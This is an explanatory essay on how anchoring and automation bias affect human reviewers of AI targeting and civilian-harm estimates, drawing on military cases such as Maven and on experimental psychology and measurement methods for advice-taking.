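# Anchoring and automation bias in human review of algorithmic targeting and damage estimates

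## How attacks are reviewed and where software gives the first answer

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated output more than its accuracy warrants, instead of checking other information. Anchoring is the tendency to shift an estimate towards a value seen earlier. Both occur in many kinds of work, and they matter in war because armed forces now use software that ranks possible targets, labels objects and people, and estimates how many civilians an attack may harm. The person who reviews the output has often seen the software's answer before forming their own, so the review may be less independent than it appears.

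An AI decision support system gives people information, labels, rankings, estimates or recommendations and leaves the formal decision to them. An autonomous weapon, once someone has activated it, selects and attacks targets without human intervention. Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out in *AI Decision Support Systems* that the Pentagon's main directive on autonomy in weapons does not cover decision support. Here, "reviewer" means anyone who must check or approve a system's output before an attack, whether an analyst, lawyer, operator or commander.

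Militaries have long used computers in targeting. In *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (2024), Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang give the example of a tool that calculates an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed. It applies a fixed formula, so the same inputs always give the same answer and an officer can check the result by hand. Machine-learning systems derive their own rules from training examples, a process nobody can repeat by hand. In *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions* (2024), a study commissioned by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), Arthur Holland Michel writes that it may be unclear why such a system produced a given output, and that its future performance may be harder to predict.

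### Systems in use in 2026

The best-documented case is the Maven Smart System, which Palantir developed and the US government owns. It takes in intelligence reports, drone video, satellite imagery, maps and other feeds (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*). *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reports that the US military uses it in every combatant command, and *Pentagon to adopt Palantir AI as core US military system* (The Business Standard) reports that one of its functions is to help identify targets for strikes. Bloomberg (2026) reported that Maven has integrated Anthropic's AI model Claude and that US forces use the system widely in operations against Iran. A Pentagon official put the number of users at over 100,000 in September 2026, up from about 50,000 in January (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K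 personnel use Maven Smart System*). These accounts of Maven's scale and purpose come mostly from officials who favour the system, and they do not establish how well anyone checks its output.

Maven appeals partly because it combines many tools in one platform. The Pentagon's AI chief said it had replaced "six, eight, ten" separate systems for analysing data (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*). Having fewer screens may well help an analyst. How far the platform will go beyond analysis is an open question. A former senior defence official interviewed for DefenseScoop's *Feinberg's new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as 'the cornerstone' for CJADC2* (2026) distinguished software that generates targets for people to review from a platform on which forces do the targeting itself.

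Israel's publicly named decision support systems include Gospel, Lavender and Where's Daddy, which Israel reportedly used in the war in Gaza, according to a review by Nadibaidze and colleagues. The review only runs to September 2024, so it does not show what Israel uses now. Homeland Security News Wire's *The Data Is the Target* reports that Russia and China are also adopting decision support systems, but does not name any.

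### One planned attack

The US military teaches targeting as a cycle, which the Joint Chiefs of Staff set out in a student guide. The cycle starts from the commander's objectives. Staff then develop targets and analyse the available weapons before the commander decides, and the results are assessed later. A deliberate, pre-planned attack may take weeks or months to go through these steps. If the target is about to move, staff have far less time.

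Suppose an air force is looking for rocket stores around a town. The software functions in this invented case are real.

The search begins with software that compares images and signals with the known signature of a type of target, or checks them for anomalies, meaning departures from a baseline of normal activity. It flags some of 10,000 buildings, including a warehouse that it labels "rocket store" with a confidence score of 85 per cent. The warehouse then appears in a ranked list. In Rosen and Anderson-Samways's worked example, each entry on such a list carries a confidence level, its sources and an estimate of civilian harm. The analyst sees the warehouse and its rank, but not the buildings that scored too low to appear or the examples used to train the software to identify a rocket store.

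The 85 per cent score reflects how closely the warehouse matches things that carried the same label in the training data. It can't be read as the share of such labels that prove right in this town unless someone has tested the software under these conditions. The two figures can differ widely when real targets are rare. If 50 of the 10,000 buildings hold rockets, and the software flags 90 per cent of those and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the rest, it flags 45 rocket stores and 199 harmless buildings, so fewer than one flag in five is correct.

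Analysts therefore have to confirm what the warehouse is. US staff assemble an electronic target folder, and the target goes through vetting (a check of the intelligence behind it) and validation (a check that attacking it fits the objectives and the rules) before planners can count on it. The Joint Chiefs of Staff set out these standards in an instruction that includes a sample checklist. Aftergood (2016), in *Joint Chiefs Urge "Due Diligence" in Targeting the Enemy*, quotes the instruction's warning that poor target development can, in extreme cases, have "negative strategic repercussions".

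Software is also used at this step. It can combine a radar return with a camera image to identify a shape on the road as a truck, translate intercepted messages, or map who calls whom. The reviewer may receive only one line, such as "six calls to enemy personnel". That line leaves out what the callers talked about, and it may not show that two apparently separate sources rest on the same intercept. In *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, a fictional account by the campaign group Airwars, an analyst has the original text of a message on screen but cannot read the dialect, and the duty translator is unavailable, so the analyst has to rely on the machine translation. Holland Michel cites O'Hair, Purvis and Brown, who reported in 1997, from three field exercises and from Bosnia, that target-recognition software tended to increase operators' workload because operators lost the history and surrounding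 context they normally relied on.

Planners next work out which aircraft and munition will destroy the warehouse with the least risk and waste. Software can suggest a course of action, sometimes with alternatives, based on the constraints someone has entered. In Rosen and Anderson-Samways's example, the target prepares to move, so the analyst asks for new options that use only aircraft already on station. The revised option has a larger blast radius and a new damage estimate. The officers can weigh both because the software shows them, but it won't show options such as waiting a day or sending a patrol to look unless someone has told it to consider them.

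A collateral damage estimate forecasts the harm an attack will cause to civilians and civilian objects. A user enters the weapon, how the aircraft will deliver it, the type of target and how close civilians are into a software tool, which returns a score. The ICRC report names two US tools of this kind, DCiDE and FAST-CD. Many armed forces also set a non-combatant casualty cut-off value, the number of expected civilian deaths above which an attack needs higher-level approval.

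A sample slide from a 2017 talk on targeting, made available by the International Society for Military Law and the Law of War (ISMLLW, 2018), shows how little of this may reach the final reviewer. The target is a headquarters and the weapon is a Mk-82 bomb. The damage estimate is at level five, the level at which planners estimate casualties, and gives 250 for the day and 12 for the night. The conclusion below it is "Night time attack only". This is useful to a reviewer, because attacking at night removes most of the expected harm. The slide does not show how many people planners assumed would be nearby at night, or when anyone last checked.

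A legal adviser then examines whether the warehouse is a lawful target and whether the plan respects the limits on harm to civilians. The adviser seldom starts from raw images, and instead receives the folder, the proposed weapon and the estimate together. An early error can therefore affect every later step. If the first label was wrong and families live in the warehouse, an estimate that treats the building as unoccupied will leave them out. Holland Michel describes the same danger when one system identifies a threat, a second plans the response and a third picks the weapon, with fewer people to stop a mistake along the way.

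Under the law of armed conflict, people make the decisive judgements, including whether a person or object is a lawful target and whether the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the anticipated military advantage. The ICRC's view is that those who plan, decide on and carry out attacks may use software to inform these judgements but remain responsible for them.

US military lawyers teach a similar point about the damage estimate, which their course material describes as "not itself a decision". The commander decides whether to approve the attack, refuse it or send it back with questions. The worry is that software will make questioning a proposal harder. The ICRC argues in its report that when software merges many analyses into one proposal, the commander may have nothing left to judge except whether to trust the system. Speed adds to this worry, though supporters of these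 tools say quick analysis also benefits civilians because staff can consult more information before an attack. The ICRC accepts that this is possible, but notes that slowing down, which soldiers call tactical patience, is a recognised way to reduce civilian casualties. Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that critics at a hearing in Washington in September 2026 warned that targeting with AI may move faster than humans can check it.

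After a strike, staff assess whether the bomb destroyed the target and whether it harmed civilians. Their findings inform decisions about whether to attack again or open an investigation. Images will confirm that a building is gone but may reveal little about who was inside, and an assessor who opens a file titled "rocket store" has reason to record the strike as a success.

### Too much trust and too little

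Automation bias concerns how a reviewer reaches a conclusion, so it can be present even when the conclusion is right. In the Airwars story, a scoring system rates a man's likelihood of belonging to the enemy force at seven out of ten. The analyst has three minutes to review the evidence, skips part of it and confirms the rating. Even if the man is a fighter, the analyst has relied on the score instead of completing the check.

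A wrong output can lead to two kinds of error. A commission error is acting on the wrong output. According to Homeland Security News Wire, US forces came close to this in 2026, when they nearly boarded a Chinese commercial ship after an AI system led analysts to believe it was carrying nuclear components to Iran. The incident alone does not prove automation bias, because analysts can be misled even after checking everything available to them. An omission error is missing something because the system did not flag it. For example, if the mapping software has no marker for a clinic beside the warehouse, a reviewer may see a clear map and not look at the photographs.

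Anchoring can pull a reviewer's own estimate towards the software's even when the software has made no error, as long as the reviewer sees the software's figure early. Suppose a reviewer reads that an attack will probably kill 12 civilians, then learns that displaced families have moved in next door and raises the estimate to 18. Without seeing the first figure, the same reviewer might have responded to the news with an estimate of 40.

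Algorithm aversion is the opposite of automation bias. It occurs when a person rejects an automated output that they should have followed, as when an operator, after a week of false alarms, dismisses a correct warning that there are people on the roof. *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) mentions the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov, who in 1983 disbelieved a computer warning of an American missile launch. His distrust was not algorithm aversion, because the warning was false. A high rate of rejected outputs does not by itself show that reviewers are doing their job well, since some of those outputs may have been correct.

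### Labels, rankings and numbers

The form of an output affects what a reviewer is likely to get wrong. A label such as "armoured vehicle" changes the reviewer's question from "what is this?" to "is this an armoured vehicle?", and an ambiguous image will often support a yes. Reviewers may be more inclined to agree when the software also gives advice. In its observations on Holland Michel's study, the ICRC contrasts a plain classification of a vehicle with an output that gives 85 per cent confidence in an enemy tank and recommends long-range artillery. The second output gives the reviewer an identification, a threat assessment and a plan to accept or refuse together.

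A ranked list can mislead even when every entry is accurate. Reviewers work from the top, so the order affects how much attention each site gets, and sites below the last visible row get none. The list also may not show the criterion used to rank them. Rosen and Anderson-Samways give the example of a system that, because of a training error, favours low-value targets that are easy to confirm over more important ones. A reviewer could check the first ten entries carefully, find nothing wrong with any of them, and still not know that more important targets were ranked below them.

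A numerical estimate gives the reviewer a starting point and may also determine who the reviewer is. With a cut-off value of 15, an estimate of 12 stays with the local commander, while an estimate of 20 goes to a higher headquarters. An estimate is also harder to reject than a label. A reviewer who doubts that an object is a launcher can look at the picture again and see a school bus, but one who doubts an estimate of 12 has to replace it with another figure. The reviewer often has no independent count of the people in the building, so the easiest way to produce that figure is to adjust the 12.

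## Why an initial output affects later judgement

Two fields of research help explain why a reviewer who has seen the software's answer may judge differently from one who has not. Psychologists who study anchoring ask why a number pulls later estimates towards it, even when the number is random. Human factors researchers, who study how people work with equipment, ask why operators stop checking an automated aid. Trust plays some role in most accounts of automation bias, but anchoring can occur without any trust in the source.

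### Explanations of anchoring

In the best-known anchoring experiment, from 1974, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel numbered from 0 to 100 and rigged to stop at either 10 or 65. They asked participants whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African was above or below that number, and then asked them to estimate the percentage. People who saw 10 estimated 25 per cent, and people who saw 65 estimated 45 per cent (recounted in Collins, 2025, *Is following AI advice “anchoring bias”?*).

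Tversky and Kahneman proposed that people start from the number they have seen, move away from it and stop too early. Nicholas Epley and Thomas Gilovich later described this as a loop in which a person checks whether the starting value is plausible, moves some distance if it isn't, and repeats this until they reach a value that seems plausible. For example, a reviewer who considers any figure between 20 and 50 civilian deaths plausible would stop near 20 if they started from 12, but near 50 if they started from 80.

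It is less clear that people adjust this way from a number someone else gives them. Epley and Gilovich (2004), in *Are adjustments insufficient?*, found that people do adjust from anchors they come up with themselves and know to be wrong, such as 0°C for the freezing point of vodka. They found no such process for uncertain values from an outside source, and a damage estimate on a screen is a value of that kind. Later researchers dropped the distinction and applied the adjustment account to both kinds of anchor.

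A second explanation is selective recall. Thomas Mussweiler and Fritz Strack proposed in 1999 that people treat the anchor as a hypothesis and look for facts that fit it. A reviewer who reads "12" might think of the shops that close early and the family that left last month, and base an estimate on them. This account once had wide support, but later experiments by Harris and colleagues (2019) and Bahník (2021) failed to find the effects it predicts.

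A third explanation, which Shane Frederick and Daniel Mochon offered in 2012, is that the anchor changes how people use the scale. After seeing 12, a reviewer may feel that 40 is a large number of deaths, and so choose a smaller number to express the same belief about who is in the building. If this is right, answers to a question on another scale, such as how many floors are occupied, should show less of the effect.

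If the adjustment account is right and people move away from the anchor step by step, those with less time should end up closer to it. Röseler, Incerti and colleagues (2025) tested this in four experiments with 898 participants in total, reported in *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*. They registered their plans in advance so that they could not choose a favourable analysis afterwards.

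In the first experiment, 180 people estimated the lengths of rivers after a hint that was either twice or half the true length. Estimates averaged 1,567 km higher after high hints than after low ones. A two-minute limit cut the median time for the task from 266 to 124 seconds, but the gap was only slightly larger with the limit (1,629 km) than without it (1,507 km), a difference that chance could easily explain. In the fourth experiment, some of the 368 participants had seven seconds per answer. The results again showed strong anchoring and no effect of the time limit. Across all four experiments, the correlation between time pressure and anchoring was 0.02, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.045 to 0.086.

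The other two experiments are weaker evidence because neither produced ordinary anchoring, so they can't show whether haste makes it stronger. In one, people marked distances between cities on a line instead of typing a number, and high anchors led to lower estimates. In the other, people chose between two possible counts of a letter, and the anchor had no detectable effect. Röseler and colleagues also acknowledge that the adjustment account never specified how long a step takes, so a defender could say that people finish adjusting in well under a second. They reject the current version of the model but still think some form of adjustment is the most promising explanation, perhaps one in which people move back and forth.

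None of the three explanations has firm support, although the effect itself is large when people type a number after seeing one. The results on time suggest that giving military reviewers a few extra minutes to think about the same figure may not reduce its influence. But the river experiment excluded anyone who reported looking up the answers, so it can't show how extra time affects people who use it to gather information. Extra time may help much more when a reviewer uses it to obtain new footage.

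### Explanations of automation bias

A reviewer may accept a label without ever opening the photographs behind it, which is a different problem from studying them and adjusting too little. Kathleen Mosier, Linda Skitka and their colleagues, who studied airline pilots in the 1990s, explained automation bias as a mental shortcut in which the automated cue becomes a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". People try to save effort, and a ready answer lets them stop searching.

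In a 1992 flight simulator study, an automated checklist told pilots to shut down the engine that was not on fire. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) reports that 75 per cent of them did so, compared with 25 per cent of pilots using a traditional checklist. The cockpit instruments contradicted the advice in both cases. Because some pilots made the mistake even without automation, only the difference of 50 percentage points can be attributed to automation.

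Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey put more emphasis on attention. Their review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), found that complacency, meaning poorer detection of a system's failures, arises when operators have several tasks and the manual tasks compete with the automated one for their attention. An analyst who is answering a radio and following two drone feeds has good reason to neglect the feed that software is already monitoring. Divided attention can't be the whole explanation, because a 2017 review by Lyell and Coiera found automation bias in people with a single task, such as reading a heart trace.

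An initial output may also affect later judgement because reviewers trust automation too much. Mary Dzindolet and colleagues found in 2002 that most participants expected an automated aid to do much better than a human one before they had used either. Trust in the automated aid rose when the experimenters explained why it might make mistakes, even though participants had learned that it made twice as many errors as they did. Errors may have seemed less serious to participants who could explain them.

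Under the shortcut account, the output merely replaces a search, so seeing evidence against it should be enough for the reviewer to correct a mistake. Under the overtrust account, the mistake can survive that evidence because the reviewer trusts the system too much. Jovchevski and colleagues therefore distinguish weak automation bias, in which a person follows the output without consulting accessible evidence against it, from strong automation bias, in which the person considers that evidence and follows the output anyway.

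Suppose the software labels a warehouse "rocket store", but a recent photograph shows laundry on its roof. An analyst who approves the label without opening the photograph shows weak bias. An analyst who sees the laundry, concludes that a family lives there and still approves the label because "the system has more data" shows strong bias. Requiring analysts to open every photograph would help the first analyst but might not help the second, who needs to know when the system fails.

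Experiments give some support to both accounts. Skitka and colleagues found only a weak link between belief in the superiority of computers and commission errors when checking took effort. In their earlier work, where all the evidence was easy to see, the same belief strongly predicted whether people obeyed a wrong recommendation. This suggests that effort matters most when evidence is hard to reach and trust matters most when it is easy to see. A 2024 experiment by Klingbeil and colleagues bears on the second situation. Participants judged whether another player in a game would cooperate. Among those who thought it very unlikely, 6 per cent cooperated without advice and 44 per cent did so when AI advice encouraged it. Advice attributed to a human expert had no significant effect. The players had already made their own judgement, so a failure to search can't easily explain the change. However,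 the game had small stakes, and the experiment can't show how often trained officers would do the same.

A reviewer can show either form of bias only if there was evidence they could reasonably have used. Jovchevski and colleagues include information that someone with the right expertise could recognise as contradictory, but exclude material that is technically available but too difficult to obtain. They apply this standard to reports that Israeli analysts spent only seconds on some targets proposed by the Lavender system. They argue that if the analysts had no time to verify anything, the resulting deaths were not due to automation bias and are better described as the result of wrongful use of the system. This distinction is useful because the word "bias" can suggest a flaw in the analyst's thinking when the analyst was ordered to work too fast.

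People can also defer to an output they do not trust if they have an incentive to do so. In a survey of Canadian judges and lawyers, many respondents doubted that tools for scoring the risk of reoffending were reliable but preferred to use them because the scores reduced the professional risk of making a decision. A military reviewer could approve a doubtful output for the same reason.

### The case for following advice

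In many experiments, moving towards wrong advice counts as bias. Jason Collins, who writes on behavioural economics, objects that it is reasonable to follow informative advice, even though doing so will sometimes lead to error. His main example is a pair of experiments by Rastogi and colleagues (2022), in which online workers predicted, with help from a statistical model, whether students would pass a course.

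The experimenters told the workers that the model was 85 per cent accurate and chose training examples on which it was. In the first experiment's main task, they reversed eight of the model's 36 predictions, which lowered its accuracy to 58 per cent. Workers with 25 seconds per case disagreed with the reversed predictions more often than workers with 10 seconds, and the experimenters interpreted this as a reduction in anchoring. Collins reads the effect as barely significant. He also points out that disagreement alone can't show whether workers adjusted from an anchor or accepted the model's answer by default and rejected it only when they had a clear reason to.

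In the second experiment, workers who saw the model's prediction did worse than unaided workers when the model was wrong and better when it was right, and overall accuracy was much the same. The researchers took the worse results as evidence of harmful anchoring. But workers could have avoided every error that came from the model only by ignoring it, and they had no reason to ignore a model that they had been told was 85 per cent accurate and had seen perform at that level.

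Collins thinks people more often give good advice too little weight. He reanalysed data from Dietvorst and colleagues (2018), who let participants alter a model's forecasts. Participants who could change any ten forecasts made them less accurate on average, while those who could move each forecast by up to ten points made no difference to accuracy. He also cites a review of 106 experiments by Vaccaro and colleagues (2024), in which people working with AI usually did worse than the better of the two alone. Yaniv (2004), in *Receiving Other People's Advice*, found that respondents also tended to give a human adviser's opinion less weight than their own.

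Jovchevski and colleagues argue that trust is excessive whenever it goes beyond the system's real abilities, however confident the person feels. They are replying to a version of the objection that an expert who abandons a correct judgement merely lacked confidence in it and deferred sensibly. In their example, a loan officer thinks that an applicant with an irregular income is probably creditworthy. The officer knows that the scoring system has too little data on such applicants, but accepts its "high risk" label because it has usually been right. That is bias even if the officer was unsure, because the officer knew why the system's general record did not apply to this case.

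The reply works for the loan officer but not for Rastogi's workers, who had no way to find out that the stated accuracy was false. They relied on the model more than its accuracy warranted, but they reasoned well from what they knew. If an army tells its reviewers that a system is right 85% of the time and the true figure is 58%, whoever supplied the number is mainly at fault.

Counting only the bad outcomes also exaggerates the harm. Jovchevski and colleagues cite an experiment by Rosbach and colleagues (2025) in which pathologists estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples. In 67 of 560 estimates made with AI help, they adopted advice that contradicted their own earlier assessment. This made 38 estimates worse and 29 better. The difference is small enough to be chance, although the 38 cases alone would look like clear evidence of bias.

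### How much weight the software deserves

A simple model shows how far a reviewer should move. Suppose a reviewer makes an estimate H before seeing the software's estimate A, and then combines them as (1 − w)·H + w·A. The weight w is the share of the distance from H to A that the reviewer should cover. Let h and a be the typical errors of the reviewer and the software (their standard deviations), and let r be the correlation between those errors. At r = 0 the errors are unrelated, and at r = 1 they rise and fall together. If neither source leans consistently too high or too low, the expected squared error of the combined estimate is

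(1 − w)²·h² + w²·a² + 2w(1 − w)·r·h·a

The best weight is the one that makes this as small as possible. Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives

w = (h² − r·h·a) / (h² + a² − 2r·h·a)

*Combining Forecasts (Part 2)* gives the general formula for any number of estimates. The more an estimate's errors overlap with those of the others, the less weight it should get. The table applies the two-estimate formula to a reviewer whose typical error is 4 deaths.

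| Software's typical error (a) | Correlation of errors (r) | Best weight on software (w) | Typical error after combining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0.80 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 2.0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.50 | 2.8 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 0.50 | 3.9 |
| 6 | 0 | 0.31 | 3.3 |

In the first row, if the reviewer's own estimate is 20 deaths and the software's is 10, the best combined estimate is 12. A reviewer who moves from 20 to 12 has adjusted by the right amount, though an observer might suspect anchoring. A reviewer who stopped at 16 would be giving the software too little weight. This example illustrates Collins's objection. A shift towards the output, which researchers often measure as the "weight of advice", is not evidence of bias until someone has compared it with the weight the output deserved.

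The objection holds only if the software is as accurate as the reviewer believes. If its typical error is actually 6 and the reviewer still gives it a weight of 0.8, the combined estimate has a typical error of about 4.9, which is larger than the reviewer's error would have been without the software.

The second row shows the effect of shared errors. The software is as accurate as in the first row, but its errors have a correlation of 0.5 with the reviewer's. This raises the software's best weight to 1, so the reviewer's estimate adds nothing. When the two sources differ in accuracy, this happens when r reaches a/h, the ratio of the smaller error to the larger. Above that point, the reviewer tends to make the same mistakes as the software, but larger. The formula then gives the software a weight greater than 1, and the best estimate lies on the opposite side of the software's figure from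 the reviewer's. When both are equally accurate, each gets half the weight whatever the value of r, but averaging them helps little if they share most of their errors. At r = 0.9, the typical error falls only from 4 to 3.9.

Errors can coincide because judgements share sources. *Why Are Experts Correlated?* models the agreement between judges and finds that correlation among the cues they use is central to it. If the software counted 12 people from a drone feed that did not show the basement, a reviewer who recounts from the same feed will also miss anyone in the basement. In the model, extra judges typically help more than extra cues, so a second person who reads the same images separately may still help by catching a careless count, though not by finding people in the basement.

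The formula treats an overestimate and an underestimate of civilian deaths as equally bad, and it can't correct an error that both sources make every time. It also needs values for h, a and r, which an armed force can learn only by comparing many past estimates with what investigators later found.

Seeing the output first also means that H is no longer a separate estimate. Suppose the reviewer in the first row sends only the final figure of 12 to a commander who already has the software's 10. The commander may take the near agreement as confirmation, although the reviewer gave the software's figure four-fifths of the weight in reaching 12. If the reviewer had sent the original estimate of 20, the commander would have seen that something needed checking. A reviewer can therefore be right to follow the software and still be of little use as a check on it.

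Bias here means giving an output more weight than its accuracy and independence justify. A reviewer can usefully check an output only with information that does not depend on it, such as an estimate made before seeing it or evidence the software did not have. In the basement case, the reviewer could learn more by phoning someone who lives on the street than by looking at the drone feed a third time.

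## How the effect is measured

To measure how far an output moves people, researchers need to know their initial judgment. In the most common design, which psychologists call the judge-advisor system, a participant answers a question, sees advice and answers again. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), participants made a yes-or-no prediction about a person, saw an AI's prediction and decided again. They rated their confidence both times, so the experiment could also detect advice that made people surer without changing their answer.

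### Experimental designs

A final answer close to the software's is hard to interpret unless the reviewer also gave an answer before seeing the software's. Suppose the software estimates 6 deaths and two reviewers both settle on 7, but one first answered 20 and the other first answered 7. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018) gives this ambiguity as a reason for asking before and after. First answers also let researchers calculate how accurate the best possible combination of person and software would have been, which is the benchmark in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024).

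Asking reviewers for an estimate before showing them the software's figure changes the task. Someone who has typed 20 may feel committed to it, whereas many military reviewers see the figure before they have formed any view. An experiment can copy that workflow by showing one group the figure from the start and giving a control group the same evidence without it. If the control group's estimates average 20 deaths and the estimates of a group shown a figure of 8 average 13, then seeing the figure lowered estimates by 7 on average, provided that reviewers were randomly assigned to the groups. But this design yields no first estimates, so researchers can't tell whether every reviewer moved by 7 or half of them moved by 14.

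In a third design, researchers show different groups different values for the same case. If reviewers who see 4 give lower estimates than reviewers who see 20, and the groups are otherwise alike, the value they saw caused the difference. Comparing both groups with a control group that sees no value shows whether the low value lowered estimates, the high value raised them, or both.

Researchers can also combine designs. *An online randomised controlled trial of prognosticating imminent death* asked clinicians for estimates before and after they received advice, which was randomly assigned to come from an algorithm or another clinician. On average, participants moved their estimates 44 per cent of the way towards the advice when it came from the algorithm and 31 per cent when it came from the clinician. The comparison shows which source had more influence, but not how much influence either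 should have had.

### How far an estimate moves

Those percentages are weights of advice. The formula is

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

A reviewer who first expects 12 deaths, sees the software's estimate of 4 and settles on 7 has a weight of (7 − 12)/(4 − 12) = 0.625. A weight of 0 means the reviewer kept their first estimate, and a weight of 1 means they adopted the software's. If the reviewer instead moves away from the software's estimate, from 12 to 16, the weight is −0.5.

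Whether a weight of 0.625 is too high depends on how accurate the software is compared with the reviewer. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) compares its pathologists' behaviour with a rational benchmark of about 0.5 and with the weight of 0.3 that people typically give to advice. The 0.5 benchmark is right only when the person and the adviser are equally accurate, and the 0.3 doesn't show how much weight people should give.

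If the reviewer's first estimate equals the software's estimate of 4, the formula divides by zero. *Belief Revision and Delusions* explains that a final answer of 4 could then mean that the reviewer either stuck to the first estimate or followed the advice. Its experiment excluded 2.33 per cent of answers for this reason. Such trials can still matter, because agreement can make people more confident. *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization* found that the closer advice was to people's first opinions, the more it raised their confidence, even when they gave it no weight. A reviewer might stop looking for evidence once the software confirms their estimate, and the weight of advice would not show this.

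*Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) warns that the ratio also becomes unstable when the advice is close to the reviewer's initial estimate. Small revisions can then produce the largest values in the data. A reviewer who starts at 12, sees 11 and ends at 14 has a weight of −2. If the same reviewer ends at 9, the weight is 3.

Many researchers clip extreme weights, replacing those below 0 with 0 and those above 1 with 1. Suppose four reviewers each estimate 12, see the software's estimate of 4, and give final estimates of 16, 12, 10 and 8. Their weights are −0.5, 0, 0.25 and 0.5, with a mean of 0.06. Clipping changes the first weight to 0 and triples the mean to 0.19, because the reviewer who moved away from the software's estimate now counts as having ignored it. *Advice-Taking for Objective Face Age Estimates Relative to Subjective Face Trustworthiness Estimates* instead removed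 weights below −1.3 or above 1.3 and replaced the remaining outliers with less extreme values. These steps affected fewer than 2 per cent of trials, so they probably did little harm. Where extreme values are common, researchers should report results with and without them.

Rosbach and colleagues use a version of the measure that always falls between 0 and 1. It divides the distance a person moved by the sum of that distance and the distance remaining between their final estimate and the advice. This prevents extreme values but loses the direction of the move. If the software's figure is 4, the reviewer who moved away from it, from 12 to 16, scores 4/(4 + 12) = 0.25, and the one who moved towards it, from 12 to 10, gets the same score, 2/(2 + 6) = 0.25.

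A mean weight can also hide how people used the advice. Love, Gronau and colleagues (2024), in *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy*, point out that someone who ignores the advice 70 per cent of the time and adopts it completely 30 per cent of the time has a mean weight of 0.3 without ever averaging it with their own estimate. Himmelstein (2022) models whether people use advice separately from how far they move towards it. The difference matters to an armed force because if every reviewer moves 30 per cent of the way towards the software's figure, each estimate still contains most of the reviewer's own judgement, but if reviewers copy the figure in three cases out of ten, those three cases get no independent check.

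Love and colleagues avoid the ratio by plotting how far a person moved on each trial against how far the advice was from that person's first estimate. The slope of the line is the weight given to the advice. Each person made many similar judgements, so the researchers could plot everyone's results separately and see who averaged their estimate with the advice and who switched between ignoring it and copying it.

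Mixed-effects regression extends this idea to many people and cases at once. Rebholz, Biella and Hutter (2024), in *Mixed-effects regression weights for advice taking and related phenomena*, propose it as a replacement for ratios. If H is the first estimate, A the advice and F the final estimate, the model is

F = (1 − w)·H + w·A + error

A conference poster by Rebholz (2023) sets out the weight w as an average plus an adjustment for each person and each case. The adjustments allow for reviewers who are easily swayed and images that are hard to read. Because this method involves no division, a trial on which H and A are nearly equal can no longer dominate the result. But if the reviewer and the software rely on the same information, H and A rise and fall together, and their contributions are hard to separate in the regression.

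Regression can also overstate the influence of advice when people make their second estimate by looking at the case again. In Rosbach and colleagues' experiment, pathologists estimated the percentage of tumour cells in the same images twice, two weeks apart, with AI help only the second time. If the true percentages vary between images with a standard deviation of 20 points, and the first look, the second look and the AI each have independent errors with a standard deviation of 10 points, a pathologist who ignored the AI would still show a regression weight of 0.44 on its predictions, because the second estimate and the AI's prediction both correlate with the true percentage.

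The experiment's figure was also 0.44, but the match is a coincidence of the chosen numbers. Pathologists probably tend to repeat their own errors, which would make the distortion smaller. Still, no group looked twice without AI, so the experiment can't show how much of the 0.44 came from the AI.

### Comparing groups that saw different values

The standard measure for groups that see different values, or anchors, is the anchoring index, which divides the difference between the groups' median answers by the difference between their anchors. If reviewers who see 4 give a median answer of 8, and reviewers who see 20 give a median of 14, the index is (14 − 8)/(20 − 4) = 0.375. An index of 0 means the anchors made no difference to the median answers, and 1 means the median answers differed by as much as the anchors.

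The size of the index depends partly on which anchors the experimenters choose. In *Measures of Anchoring in Estimation Tasks*, Jacowitz and Kahneman (1995) asked a separate group to estimate each quantity without an anchor. They then set the anchors at the 15th and 85th percentiles of that group's answers, which made results comparable across questions. In a military test, this would mean showing reviewers figures that some of their colleagues would have reached unaided.

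A variant measures each anchored group against the unanchored median. If that median is 10, the low anchor has an index of (8 − 10)/(4 − 10) = 0.33 and the high anchor (14 − 10)/(20 − 10) = 0.40. *Cognitive Biases of Consumers' Risk Perception of Foodborne Diseases in China* had no unanchored answers and used an official estimate of how common the diseases were instead. This mixes anchoring with errors that people would have made without an anchor. If the true value in the military example were 6, using it instead of the unanchored median would raise the high anchor's index from 0.40 to 0.57 with the same answers.

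### How often reviewers go wrong

A label such as "hostile" can't be partly changed, so experiments with labels measure the switching rate, the share of trials on which people change their first answer after seeing advice. In *Algorithm, Expert, or Both?* (2024), participants saw advice only when it contradicted them, because agreeing advice had changed no decisions in a pilot with ten students. This saves time, but participants learned that the advice they saw always disagreed with them, which may have affected how they read it.

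Switches can improve a decision, so researchers also need to know which judgements were correct. A negative consultation is a switch from a correct first judgement to a wrong one after wrong advice. When the answer is a number, researchers must first choose a threshold that separates right from wrong. Rosbach and colleagues used 25 per cent tumour cells, the minimum for a type of DNA test. If the true value is 27 per cent, a move from 26 to 24 after wrong advice counts as a negative consultation. But if the true value is 60 per cent, a move from 60 to 30 does not count, because both answers are above the threshold. A military test that used only the casualty cut-off value would also miss large shifts that stayed on one side of it.

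The same reviewer behavior can produce very different error rates depending on the denominator. Suppose reviewers label 1,000 objects and the software is wrong about 100 of them. Of those 100, the reviewers first label 80 correctly and make the same mistake as the software on the other 20, which they don't correct. They then abandon 16 of their 80 correct answers. Those 16 are 20% of the software's errors that reviewers first labeled correctly, 16% of all the software's errors, and 1.6% of all objects.

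| What is counted | Divided by | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| 16 negative consultations | All 1,000 trials | 1.6% |
| 16 negative consultations | 100 trials with wrong advice | 16% |
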